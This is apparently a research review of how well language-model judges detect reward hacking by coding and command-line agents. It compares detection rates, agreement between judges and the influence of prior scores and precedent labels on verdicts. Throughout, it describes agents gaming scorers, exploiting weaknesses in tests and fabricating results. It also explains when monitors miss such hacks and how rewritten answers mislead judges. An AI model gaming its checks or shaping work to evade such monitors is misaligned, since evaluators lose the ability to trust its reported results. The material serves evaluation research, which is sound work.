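Suppose 2% of runs are hacks, and a judge has a true-positive rate of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. Out of 10,000 runs, 200 are hacks and the judge flags 160 of them. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 legitimate runs. So 160 of its 650 flags, or about 25%, are correct.

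The table shows how this share changes for a judge that catches 80% of hacks.

| Share of runs that are hacks | Flags that are hacks, FPR of 5% | Flags that are hacks, FPR of 1% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 94% | 99% |
| 10% | 64% | 90% |
| 2% | 25% | 62% |

Even for the best judges, the share of flags that are right depends on how common hacks are. In Quan and colleagues' comparison, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the lowest false-positive rate, 2.2%, and its accuracy implies that it caught about 89% of hacks. Half of the examples were hacks, so about 98% of its flags were right. If only 2% of the examples had been hacks, the same error rates would have made about 45% of its flags right.

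A judge like this can still save people a lot of reading. In the example, they would read 650 runs instead of 10,000 and find 160 of the 200 hacks. METR estimated that its staff could handle a false-positive rate of about 5% during an evaluation.

When hacks are rare, estimating how many a judge misses also requires reading many runs. The judge in the example clears 9,350 runs, 40 of which are hacks. A random sample of 500 cleared runs would contain about two hacks on average, too few for a good estimate of the true-positive rate.

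### How often judges agree

Reliable labels are scarce, so researchers often check one judge against another. *BAITBENCH* has one of the more detailed comparisons, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judging 1,258 runs by seven agents. Its planted shortcuts raise an agent's score on a public test set but not on a hidden one.

The grading had two stages. In the first, the judge classified the submitted solution as a reward hack, not a hack, or unclear, and gave a probability with supporting evidence. Only flagged runs went to the second stage, where a judge identified the kind of hack. The second judge was told that an earlier judge had flagged the run, but was also told not to assume that hacking had occurred. The published hack rates come from the first stage, so seeing the earlier verdict couldn't have raised them, but it may have made the second judge more likely to name a kind of hack where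 there was none.

The judges agreed on at least 91% of each agent's runs, except for Gemini 3 Flash's, where they agreed on 87.2% (kappa 0.740). Agreement was highest on GPT-5.4's runs, at 97.8% (kappa 0.956). The judges agreed on about 97% of runs on each of the two tasks with a real pattern to learn.

On the third task, the labels were coin flips, so no honest method could do better than 50% in the long run. The judges agreed on 86.4% of runs on this task, but kappa was only 0.521. GPT-5.4 flagged 88 of the 420 runs and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 49, with only 41 flagged by both. The judges therefore agreed on fewer than half of the runs that at least one of them considered a hack, and their high overall agreement came mostly from runs that both cleared.

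This task was difficult because a judge has to decide whether a score of 60% is luck or the result of fitting the solution to the test labels. In the smallest version, the public test set has 20 rows, and random guessing gets at least 12 of them right about a quarter of the time.

On the other tasks, the judges also all saw the scores on both the public and the hidden test set, and the prompt listed the shortcut planted in each task. This is legitimate evidence under the benchmark's definition, which counts a submission as a hack if it shows the expected gap between the two scores. But two judges can then agree because they read the same number. The researchers found much larger gaps in flagged runs than in cleared ones, and rightly treated this as a check on consistency, since the judges had seen the gaps.

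The judges also received "metadata" about each run. The paper doesn't list what this contained, so it isn't clear whether judges could see the agent model's name or which of the two prompts the agent had received. One prompt only asked for a high score, while the other warned against shortcuts that don't generalise. The warning reduced the measured hack rate by 6.2 percentage points on average, which is small enough that a modest change in the judges' error rates could distort it.

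Even with those fields removed, a judge might have inferred the prompt from the agent's remarks. In matched pairs of runs that the judges flagged under both prompts, agents explicitly questioned the validity of their own method in 26.5% of the runs with the warning and 9.7% of those without. Such remarks might also make hacks easier to catch in the warned group, which would make the warning appear less effective than it was.

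The researchers tested whether judges favoured agents from their own model family. They compared how much the two judges differed on those agents with how much they differed on agents from neither family. They found no clear effect, with estimates of −0.8 percentage points for Claude and +2.5 for GPT and both confidence intervals including zero. A third judge, GLM-5.2, unrelated to any of the agents, flagged 59.5% of the runs, close to the original judges' average of 57.1%. It agreed with GPT-5.4 on 96.4% of runs and with Claude Opus 4.6 on 93.5%.

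These results don't establish that the judges were right. All three read the same evidence under the same instructions, and the test for favouritism could not detect a bias that both judges shared. On the 25 runs with human labels, most of them difficult, Claude and GPT each matched the person's label on only 19.

### When a judge supplies the labels

If the reference labels come from a judge, testing other judges against them measures agreement with that judge rather than accuracy. The judge in the base-rate example flags 650 of 10,000 runs, including 160 of the 200 real hacks. If researchers used its verdicts as labels, a perfect judge would flag only 160 of the 650 runs labelled as hacks, so it would appear to catch 25% of hacks. An exact copy of the first judge would appear to catch all of them.

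Errors in the labels can make a judge's score too low, or too high if the judge makes the same errors. Researchers can't tell which has happened from the score alone.

This affects about three quarters of the examples in Quan and colleagues' comparison. Of the 5,021 examples, 2,146 had labels verified by a language model and another 1,605 had no recorded verification. The problem is less serious than in the calculation above, because the datasets' makers had prompted for hacks and legitimate responses separately, so the labels didn't depend only on a judge's opinion. But if the verifying model removed examples that it couldn't recognise as hacks, the remaining ones will be easier for other models too.

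People verified the labels only for MALT and TRACE, the datasets on which the strong judges did worst. Part of their lower accuracy on these datasets could therefore come from how the labels were made. To test this, people would have to label a random sample from the other datasets without seeing the existing labels or any judge's verdict.

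## How detection changes with the evidence a judge sees

Giving one judge several versions of the same transcripts can show how much detection depends on what the judge reads, because the runs and their labels stay fixed. Bercovich did this with *Terminal Wrench*, a dataset of agent runs on 331 command-line tasks whose scorers an agent can fool.

### The same hacks in three versions

To collect hacks, Bercovich instructed the agent in its prompt to look for ways to pass the scorer without solving the task as intended. Three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) produced 3,632 hacks. For comparison, the dataset includes 2,352 runs in which the same models solved tasks properly without this instruction.

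Each hack exists in three versions. The original has all of the agent's messages, commands and results. In the sanitized version, a language model rewrote the messages to remove explicit mentions of hacking but kept the commands and results. The stripped version has no agent messages. GPT-5.4 read each transcript and gave it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.

| Version of the hacks | AUROC | Hacks caught at a 5% false-positive rate | Average score, hacks | Average score, legitimate runs |
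|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 0.968 | 82% | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| Sanitized | 0.947 | 62% | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| Stripped | 0.917 | 44% | 0.82 | 0.18 |

The AUROC falls only modestly, but the share of hacks caught almost halves. This is because some legitimate runs had high scores, so a threshold that flags only 5% of legitimate runs has to be strict. The figures for the original version imply a threshold of at least 0.77. Many stripped hacks still looked suspicious to the judge, but their scores fell below the threshold.

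The average score of the legitimate runs is the same in all three rows, to four decimal places. The judge therefore seems to have scored these runs only once, with their messages intact, so the last row compares hacks without messages to complete legitimate runs. An honest agent often explains why it changed a file, and the change may look worse without that explanation. If researchers removed the messages from every transcript, the judge might therefore raise more false alarms, and 0.917 would be too optimistic. The missing messages were also a visible difference between the two groups, which may have affected the scores in either direction.

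Stripping the transcripts lowered AUROC more for some agents than for others. It fell from 0.980 to 0.954 for GPT-5.4's hacks, from 0.969 to 0.935 for Claude's, and from 0.964 to 0.881 for Gemini's. Bercovich suggests that some models' hacks are easier to recognise from their actions alone. A judge reading stripped transcripts would probably miss more of Gemini's hacks than of GPT-5.4's, which would make Gemini look better in a comparison than it should.

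Sanitizing reduced detection most for hacks that resemble honest work, such as a method that happens to pass despite being far too simple for the task. AUROC on these hacks fell by 0.04, about twice the overall drop.

### An instruction that only the hacks contain

The original transcripts are a seriously flawed test of the judge because they still contain the instruction to hack. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) quotes the dataset's documentation, which describes removing this instruction from the first message of the sanitized and stripped versions. Belenky and colleagues say the judge saw the instruction when it scored the originals, but the code that assembled its input is not public.

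The instruction appears in all 3,632 hacks and in none of the legitimate runs, so a judge could reach an AUROC of 1 just by checking for it. Belenky and colleagues trained a classifier that only counts words on the first two actions of each original transcript. It reached an AUROC of about 0.97, the same as GPT-5.4 reached with the whole transcript.

GPT-5.4 could have reached 0.968 by relying on the instruction, without recognising any hacks, so that figure doesn't measure how well it recognises them. This doesn't prove that it relied on the instruction. It gave 18% of the original hacks a score below the strict threshold, so it can't have treated the instruction as proof of a hack.

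The labels in this dataset depend on what the agent did, not on what someone told it to do, so the instruction is a cue rather than evidence. If the rubric excused whatever the user asked for, the instruction would be evidence in the agent's favour.

A better comparison group would be the *Terminal Wrench* runs in which an agent received the instruction but didn't hack the task. Belenky and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score 248 of these runs using the published judge prompt. The median suspicion score was 0.94, compared with 0.05 for legitimate runs without the instruction. Belenky and colleagues excluded the 248 runs when they calculated the judge's accuracy because they considered the judge right to flag them.

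That reasoning is hard to accept for runs where the agent solved the task properly. If the question is whether the run was a hack, a high score for an honest solution is a false alarm. However, about half the runs in this group earned no reward, and some of those may be failed attempts to hack, which a judge looking for attempts should flag. If nearly all the unrewarded runs scored above 0.94, the median could be that high even if the honest solutions scored low. Separate medians for the rewarded and unrewarded runs would show how much the judge was reacting to the instruction.

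Bercovich attributes the fall in AUROC, from 0.97 to 0.92, to the loss of the agent's reasoning, but the experiment can't separate this from the effect of removing the instruction. Sanitizing the original removes the instruction and changes the messages at the same time. Stripping then removes any remaining references to the instruction, but also real evidence, since an agent's messages may show that it knew its result was fabricated or that it told the user about a shortcut. Commands alone show what the agent changed but often not why. A fourth version, with the instruction deleted and the messages untouched, would have measured the effect of the instruction by itself.

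### What paraphrasing leaves behind

Belenky and colleagues wanted to train a small, cheap detector on the sanitized transcripts, so they first checked whether the rewriting had worked. They used a list of telltale phrases and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 look for messages in which the agent revealed that someone had assigned it an adversarial role. Messages that only described hacking didn't count. The check flagged 1,246 of the 3,632 sanitized hacks, or 34.3%. It also flagged two of the 2,378 runs not rewarded as hacks, or 0.08%.

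The contrast between 34.3% and 0.08% is less informative than it looks. Belenky and colleagues tuned the check on the runs not rewarded as hacks, assuming that most flags there would be mistakes, so the 0.08% partly reflects that tuning. They did not read a random sample of those runs to test the assumption. They also designed the check to miss as little as possible, accepting some false alarms, so the true share among the sanitized hacks may be below 34.3%.

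Belenky and colleagues attribute the median suspicion score of 0.94 to agents in this group discussing the adversarial instruction in their reasoning, yet their check found only two agents that mentioned being assigned such a role. Either the check missed many references, or the judge reacted to something else. The judge may have been shown the instruction itself, because the documentation mentions deleting it only from the sanitized and stripped hacks. It may also have detected real attempts to cheat.

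The leftover references may not have helped the judge much. Belenky and colleagues discarded the flagged transcripts and repeated the sanitized test with GPT-5.4 on 223 hacks and 219 legitimate runs. The AUROC was 0.951, and the judge caught 71% of hacks at a 5% false-positive rate. If the references had inflated the published results of 0.947 and 62%, both figures should have fallen. The test was small, though, so the 5% threshold depends on the scores of about 11 legitimate runs. It also used different code to run the judge.

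Still, having a model paraphrase the transcripts doesn't guarantee that the judge is blind. Deleting a fixed block of text, such as an added instruction, is easy. An agent's remarks about the instruction are harder to remove because they are often in the same sentences as its reasons for acting, which the judge may need. Researchers have to check the rewritten transcripts and test that check against transcripts that people have read.

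Discarding the transcripts that fail the check can also skew the share of hacks in a dataset. In *Terminal Wrench*, it removed about a third of the hacks but none of the legitimate baseline runs, so hacks fell from 61% to 50% of the two groups combined. This does little harm if the data is used to train a detector, but it would badly distort an experiment that measures how often agents hack.

Paraphrasing can also introduce a cue if researchers apply it to only one group. A language model had rewritten the agent's messages in every hack the small detector trained on, while the legitimate runs kept their original wording, so the detector may have learned to recognise the style of the rewriting. On test transcripts it reached an AUROC of 0.947 and caught 83% of hacks at a 5% false-positive rate. Its AUROC dropped to 0.621 when Belenky and colleagues removed the agent's messages. They took the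 drop as a sign that the detector relied on the agent's reasoning, but the loss of the rewriting style could also explain it. Having the same model rewrite both groups would remove this cue.

A second detector, trained only on transcripts without the agent's messages, scored 0.763 and caught 23% of hacks. So commands and results contain usable evidence, though a detector this small uses it poorly.

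### Removing the reasoning from every transcript

Quan and colleagues ran a cleaner test of what an agent's reasoning contributes. They kept the judge's prompt the same but removed the "thinking", the extended reasoning that some models write before they answer, from both the hacks and the legitimate examples.

| What the judge read | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen 3.5 Flash | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
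| Full transcript | 0.779 | 0.977 | 0.816 |
| Transcript without the thinking | 0.849 | 0.950 | 0.816 |
| Only the thinking | 0.655 | 0.645 | 0.588 |
| Excerpts chosen by the judge | not reported | 0.958 | 0.788 |

The figures are AUROCs. Those for Qwen3.5-4B come from 4,988 examples and those for the other two judges from a fixed set of 800, so the first column isn't directly comparable with the others.

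Removing the agent's reasoning from the transcript helped the smallest judge, hurt the strongest and made no difference to GPT-5 Nano. Quan and colleagues don't establish why. A small model may handle long texts poorly, or it may be more likely to accept an agent's justification for its actions. A stronger model may be better at using an admission in the reasoning without being misled by the rest. A transcript format that works for one judge may therefore not suit another.

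The last row shows another way to shorten the input, in which the judge first copied out the most suspicious passages and then scored only those. Qwen 3.5 Flash lost little accuracy when it did both steps. But when GPT-5 Nano chose the passages and Qwen 3.5 Flash scored them, the AUROC fell to 0.879, because a good judge can't make up for evidence that a weaker one left out. Since the passages are chosen for being suspicious, the scoring judge may also never see an innocent explanation elsewhere in the transcript.

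### Judging runs side by side

A judge can also use other runs as evidence. A strange choice by one agent may look normal if nine others made it too, or much worse if none of them did. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested this with TRACE, their set of 268 hacked and 249 legitimate coding sessions. Judges read the sessions one at a time or in groups of five or ten. GPT-5.2, the best judge, scored 45% on single sessions and 63% on groups.

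These percentages are macro F1 scores, not the share of hacks caught. For each class of runs, hacks and legitimate, F1 combines the share of the judge's verdicts for that class that are right with the share of the class that the judge finds. Macro F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. A judge that cleared all 517 sessions would have an F1 of 0 for hacks and 0.65 for legitimate runs, for a macro F1 of about 33%. GPT-5.2's 45% on single sessions was therefore not much better than clearing everything.

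Comparing sessions may have helped the judges tell hacks from honest work, or only made them more likely to flag any session. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms on single sessions but missed most of the hacks. Its score rose by 34 percentage points when it saw sessions in groups of ten, more than any other judge's. A judge that flags so few sessions could gain a lot by lowering its threshold. An AUROC for each group size would separate the two explanations, but Deshpande and colleagues report only scores based on yes-or-no verdicts.

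The prompt also favoured groups of transcripts over single ones. It told the judge to compare several transcripts and find the "outliers" that showed reward hacking. That instruction suggests there is at least one hack to find, and it makes little sense when there is only one transcript. A fairer baseline would use a prompt written for single transcripts.

The sessions are synthetic. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them in full, including the user's messages and the tool outputs, and three software engineers reviewed them. Its instructions were to write subtle misbehaviour that emerges gradually in the hacks, and thorough testing and honest reporting in the legitimate sessions. A judge may notice differences in style between the two kinds of session more easily when it sees them side by side, and hacks and legitimate sessions from natural runs might not differ in the same way.

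Judges were also better at naming the type of hack when 90% of the sessions in a group were legitimate than when 25% were. This could bias a comparison between two experimental conditions. If a researcher grouped sessions by condition, the group with more hacks would have fewer legitimate sessions for comparison, so the judge might miss more hacks there and understate the difference between conditions. Mixing the conditions at random within each group would avoid this.

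Judges also misused evidence in the transcript. Deshpande and colleagues read 34 sessions for each model and found that judges often cleared a hack because the user had accepted the result or because the agent was open about its shortcut. Sometimes the user had not noticed the hack, and the judge took the user's acceptance at face value.

### Records the transcript leaves out

Even a complete transcript may not show whether a hack worked. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records events in the software running the evaluation. It logs what the agent could access, what the agent submitted, what the scorer read and where the final score came from. Language models examine parts of these records when a question requires interpretation.

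Zheng and colleagues also tested a judge without these records. It used the task, the agent's transcript and the outcome to decide whether the run was a hack. Its accuracy was 36.4%, averaged over three attempts at each transcript. With a majority vote of the three, it missed 65% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the other runs. The full system was right in 96% of the cases where it gave a verdict.

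The transcript-only judge did worse than random guessing, which would be right about half the time. It missed 26 of 40 hacks and flagged 25 of 40 non-hacking runs, so only 29 of its 80 verdicts were correct. Random guessing would do that badly only about once in a hundred tries. Missing evidence alone would leave a judge near 50%, so something in these transcripts probably pointed it towards the wrong answer. These counts assume 40 transcripts of each kind. Zheng and colleagues describe the sample as 40 hacking and non-hacking transcripts from 26 tasks, which could also mean 40 in total, but the error rates don't fit that reading.

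The way the sample was chosen may explain this, but Zheng and colleagues don't describe it. For their main test, they picked 60 tasks on which a verdict requires evidence from the running system. If the 80 transcripts came from those tasks, the judge was given cases chosen because a transcript isn't enough to decide them. Some of the legitimate runs in the main test would also look suspicious without context. In some, the software executed the task's reference solution, and in others the agent received guidance based on that solution. A judge that saw a finished solution appear without any preceding work could reasonably suspect cheating.

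The 36% figure is therefore weak evidence of how judges perform on ordinary transcripts. The judge was presumably Claude Opus 5, which the researchers used for all their model calls. Much weaker models exceeded 90% accuracy in the comparison by Quan and colleagues. GPT-5.4 also did far better than chance when given stripped transcripts and no records from outside the run.

The comparison should also use 84% for the full system, not 96%. The 96% leaves out the 18 of 144 runs on which the system declined to give a verdict, and it was right on 121 of all 144. Its errors were still mostly cautious. It never judged a deliberate exploit to be a valid run, though in two cases it concluded only that the task had a weakness, not that the agent had used it.

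The records do let a judge check whether an attempt to cheat produced the score, which a transcript doesn't. When Zheng and colleagues had people classify 456 runs, many of the hardest attempts to classify relied on a weakness the scorer didn't have. The annotators could settle these cases only because the scorer's output and the record of the reward had been kept. A judge with only the transcript would see an attempt to cheat followed by a passing score, and might wrongly conclude that the cheating had produced the score. This mistake matters less if the rubric counts failed attempts as hacking.

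### Reference answers and rubrics

Researchers can also give a judge material from outside the run, such as a correct solution or a detailed rubric. *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied how this affects judges of ordinary tasks such as coding and open questions, rather than reward hacking. The study used 1,056 pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. A judge scored each answer separately, with or without a reference answer, and was right if it gave the better answer a clearly higher score.

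Another model then rewrote the weaker answer in each pair to exploit what a judge might take from the reference, without changing the answer's meaning or the reference itself. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the judges gained or lost when they saw the reference.

| Judge | Original pairs | Pairs with the weaker answer rewritten |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3 | +4.74 | −1.66 |
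| QwQ-32B | +4.00 | −1.15 |
| GPT-4o mini | +3.12 | −0.19 |
| o4-mini | +2.75 | −1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +2.67 | −0.47 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.57 | −4.50 |

The reference helped every judge on the original pairs and hurt every judge on the rewritten ones. Several of the losses are tiny, and GPT-4o mini's amounts to about two pairs, though DeepSeek-R1's is substantial. The consistent direction across judges is therefore better evidence than most of the individual figures. Rubrics had a similar but weaker effect, changing scores by −0.25 to +3.28 points on the original pairs and lowering them by up to 2.21 points on the rewritten ones.

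Without a reference, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell from 69.2% on the original pairs to 59.7% on the rewritten pairs. Showing it the reference lowered its accuracy on the rewritten pairs by another 1.7 points. The rewriting had evidently made the weaker answers more convincing in general, and seeing the reference did not help the judge identify them.

In a second test, the judges had to locate the error in a solution to an olympiad mathematics problem, and were given the correct official solution. Li and colleagues restyled the flawed solutions to resemble the official ones, which misled DeepSeek-R1. It failed to locate 32% of the errors it had previously found, compared with 8% when it judged the unaltered solutions again.

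These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer judges may be harder to mislead. The risk is still relevant to reward hacking, where an agent may shape its work to match what the scorer expects. A reference solution can help a judge notice that a program does none of the required work. It can also make a program look sound because its output matches the reference's, or make an honest solution look suspicious because it uses another method. Li and colleagues found that judges marked down valid answers that differed from the reference.

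## Experiments that show judges an earlier score or verdict

An earlier score with no reasons attached can change a judge's verdict, even though it gives the judge nothing to check and, unlike a reference solution, no information about the task. Psychologists call this influence of a previously seen number or label anchoring. In the classic experiment, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the UN. Those who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%.

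### A random low score

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested eight language-model judges for the same effect. GPT-5.2 wrote answers to 20 tasks, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions, from prompts that asked for competent but unexceptional work. The judges scored each answer from 0 to 5, and a score of at least 4 meant acceptance.

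The researchers kept the texts the same and changed what else the judge saw. In the baseline condition, it saw only the task, the answer and the rubric. In the revision condition, it also saw a notice that the answer was a revision. The prior-score condition added an attempt number and a "prior score" between 0 and 3.99. The researchers drew this score at random but presented it as genuine. They kept it below 4 to imitate a workflow in which only rejected answers come back for another review.

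Each judge scored each text 100 times per condition at each of four temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is. Of the 192,000 attempts, 185,271 gave a usable score. The table compares the prior-score condition with the baseline.

| Judge | Change in average score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance, percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
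| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to 0.038 | +4.2 |

Scores fell for every judge, though the interval for Llama 3.1 8B includes zero. Claude's wide interval means the size of its drop depended heavily on the text. The 100 repetitions make the averages precise for these 20 texts, but they don't show how the judges would score other texts.

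A small change in scores can change many decisions. Gemma's scores fell much less than Llama 3.2 3B's, but its acceptance rate fell more, probably because more of its scores were close to 4. The same could happen to a judge of reward hacking whose suspicion scores cluster around the threshold.

Scores near 5 have more room to fall than to rise, which could explain part of the drop. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 60 combinations of judge and text with a baseline average between 3 and 4.5. Scores fell in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.23. Because every prior score was low, the experiment didn't test whether a high one would raise scores. The attempt number may also have contributed to the drop, since it appeared only alongside the prior score.

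The effect was weakest for code review, the category closest to grading an agent's code. Scores there fell by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.28 for creative writing, 0.32 for summaries and 0.34 for factual questions. This is mildly encouraging for judges of reward hacking. But there were only five code-review texts, and their results varied more than those in the other categories, so some judges' scores could have shifted by much more than the average. The rubric, which was also used for the summaries, covered general quality and not cheating.

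### Whether the size of the earlier score matters

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether judges anchor on an earlier score as people do, in which case a prior score of 1 should lower a rating more than a prior score of 3.9. They used GPT-4.1 as the judge and a single creative-writing text, chosen because the judge had reacted strongly to it. The average score was 5.00 in the baseline, 4.80 with the revision notice and 4.36 with a prior score.

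They also recorded the probability that GPT-4.1 assigned to each possible first digit of its score. In the baseline, the model assigned 93% to "5" and 7% to "4". With a prior score, it assigned almost 100% to "4", whether the prior score was 1, 2, 3 or 3.9. The researchers call this a threshold-like pattern, in which the presence of an earlier score matters much more than its size. Llama 3.2 3B showed a weaker version, and two larger Llama models hardly reacted.

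This evidence covers only the first digit of the score. An average of 4.36 means the scores had decimals, so a difference between 4.2 and 4.5 would not show up.

The threshold pattern doesn't hold for every text, even with the same judge. For a summary that the researchers used to test remedies, GPT-4.1's score rose by 0.27 for each extra point in the prior score. If the relationship is linear, a prior score of 1 would give about 3.4, and a prior score of 3.9 would give about 4.2, almost the baseline of 4.25.

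### Wrong labels on real cases

Most judges of reward hacking return a category, so an experiment with labels is closer to their task. Kapetanovic and colleagues took 441 cases from a commercial system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. People had labelled each case compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier, Llama 3 8B, had been right on 219 cases and wrong on 222.

GPT-4.1 then judged the 222 misclassified cases again. It corrected 48 (21.62%) without metadata and 51 (22.97%) with the revision notice. When it also saw the classifier's wrong label, it corrected only 25 (11.26%).

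GPT-4.1 chose the classifier's wrong label in 65.77% of these cases without seeing it, and in 81.53% after seeing it. Most of the agreement therefore came from mistakes the two models shared, which blinding would not have prevented.

For the 219 cases that the classifier had got right, the researchers picked one of the two wrong labels at random and presented it as the earlier verdict. Without a label, GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these cases correctly. With the false label, it switched to that label in 17 of those 167 cases (10.18%), and its accuracy on all 219 fell from 76.26% to 68.49%.

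GPT-4.1 never saw a correct earlier label, so the experiment measures harmful flips but not helpful ones. It can't show whether seeing a mostly accurate classifier's labels would raise or lower GPT-4.1's overall accuracy.

The classifier's own mistakes influenced GPT-4.1 more than the random labels did. Seeing the wrong label raised GPT-4.1's agreement with it by 15.8 percentage points in the cases the classifier had misclassified and by 7.3 points in the others. A real classifier's mistake is probably more plausible than a random label, and the misclassified cases may also have been harder. In a reward-hacking evaluation, a mistaken verdict usually comes from another judge that found something suspicious, so an experiment with random labels could underestimate the effect of such a verdict.

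### Asking the judge to reason or to ignore the label

The researchers tried two additions to the prompt. One told GPT-4.1 to go through each criterion step by step before deciding, and the other told it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. The table shows the results on the compliance cases.

| Addition to the prompt | Classifier's errors corrected: no label → wrong label | Accuracy on the other cases: no label → wrong label | Correct verdicts turned into the assigned wrong one |
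|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 21.6% → 11.3% | 76.3% → 68.5% | 17 of 167 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 36.9% → 22.5% | 68.0% → 62.6% | 20 of 149 |
| Warning to ignore metadata | 29.7% → 22.5% | 74.4% → 74.4% | 7 of 163 |

Step-by-step reasoning did not reliably protect the judge from the false label. It helped GPT-4.1 correct more of the classifier's errors, with or without the false label, but made it less accurate on the cases the classifier had got right. On those cases, the false label still lowered accuracy by 5.5 points with reasoning, compared with 7.8 points without it, a difference well within the margin of error.

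The warning worked better. With it, a false label did not change accuracy on the cases the classifier had got right, although the 95% interval allows a change of about five points in either direction. Judges still corrected fewer of the classifier's errors when they saw its wrong label, 22.5% compared with 29.7% without it.

Neither the warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect of a prior score on numerical ratings. The researchers tested this only with GPT-4.1 on the single summary, where a prior score lowered the rating by 0.43 with the ordinary prompt, 0.46 with the warning and 0.63 with step-by-step reasoning. The drop was larger with reasoning because the average rating without a prior score rose from 4.25 to 4.46, while the average with one stayed at about 3.8.

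With the warning, the judge's score no longer depended on whether the prior score was high or low, but it was still lower when the judge saw any prior score than when it saw none. Without a condition that omits the prior score, a researcher would miss this drop and wrongly conclude that the warning had solved the problem.

### Recorded decisions on similar cases

A judge may also see verdicts on other cases, for example as worked examples in its rubric. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, using models that decide refund and insurance requests. Each model read a written policy, a request and three past cases with recorded decisions. The main experiment used 65 requests under paraphrased versions of nine real policies. All were close calls for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had approved each request between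 one and three times in four tries.

The past cases were near-copies of the request with a few details changed. Switching all three recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve", with no other change, raised the approval rate by 41.7 percentage points for DeepSeek and 32.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. On a second set of requests, under invented policies, the rate rose by 53.7 points for DeepSeek, 31.2 for Luna and 30.9 for Claude Haiku 5.5. These models are much newer than most of the judges that Kapetanovic and colleagues tested, so newer models aren't generally immune to earlier verdicts.

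The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the researchers removed the recorded decisions, DeepSeek approved 33.1% of requests shown next to cases that deserved approval and 59.2% of those shown next to cases that deserved denial. One possible reason is that a doubtful request looks weaker beside valid ones. The effect was about equally large on requests that human annotators would have approved and on those they would have denied, so it wasn't just a correction towards the right answer. Similarly, a mild shortcut might look innocent to a judge if the examples in its reward-hacking rubric are blatant hacks.

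The recorded decisions had a much larger effect when the past cases were near-copies of the case being judged. In one experiment by Yao and colleagues, switching the decisions changed approval by 42.7 points for near-copies, but by only 9.0 points (95% interval 0.0 to 16.5) for past cases written for a different request under the same policy. Worked examples from unrelated tasks are therefore probably less risky than verdicts on other attempts at the same task. METR, for instance, runs each task six times, and the resulting transcripts may closely resemble each other.

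The decisions also had less influence on clear cases. Switching them raised approval by 4.0 points for cases outside the borderline selection, again with past cases written for another request. In a small test where one step of arithmetic gave the right answer, DeepSeek was right 79.9% of the time without past cases, 93.8% with correctly labelled ones and 81.2% with wrongly labelled ones. The wrong labels did no visible harm in this test, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out harm.

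But a judge that gives consistent answers on its own can still follow a label. Without past cases, Luna decided 45 of the 65 requests the same way in all six tries. On those 45, switching the decisions on near-copies changed its approval rate by 27.2 points.

Yao and colleagues also tried having a model decide each past case again, without seeing the stored decision, before they showed the case to the judge. When they flipped a random quarter of the stored decisions, the new decisions removed most of the resulting distortion by one measure. The new decisions still missed the researchers' planned target because the model that made them introduced errors of its own. Removing the stored decisions worked about as well when the flips were random, but less well when the researchers flipped the decisions on the cases most likely to be retrieved.

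A judge's own earlier verdicts can have a similar effect if it grades many items in one conversation. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had 12 models give yes-or-no verdicts in code review, content moderation and nutrition, either in a new conversation or after a series of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers. The earlier answers shifted the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average. The standardised effect was roughly twice as large on items the model was unsure about. Starting a new conversation for each transcript avoids this.

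### Why findings on reasoning differ

Reasoning looks more useful in other experiments than it was for GPT-4.1. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested a small model, Qwen 3 4B, with its built-in thinking mode on and off. The model compared pairs of answers, and the researchers added a sentence claiming that 90% of people preferred one of them. Its verdicts were consistent in 86.55% of cases without thinking and 91.77% with it.

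Much of this gain may reflect a general increase in consistency rather than resistance to majority opinion. The researchers also tested irrelevant sentences, such as one about an assistant volunteering at an animal shelter. With these added, the judge's consistency was 89.19% without thinking and 93.76% with it. Without thinking, the claimed majority lowered consistency by 2.6 points more than an irrelevant sentence did. With thinking, the difference was 2.0 points.

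Consistency also doesn't distinguish harmful flips from helpful ones, so a judge that corrects a wrong verdict counts as less consistent than one that keeps it.

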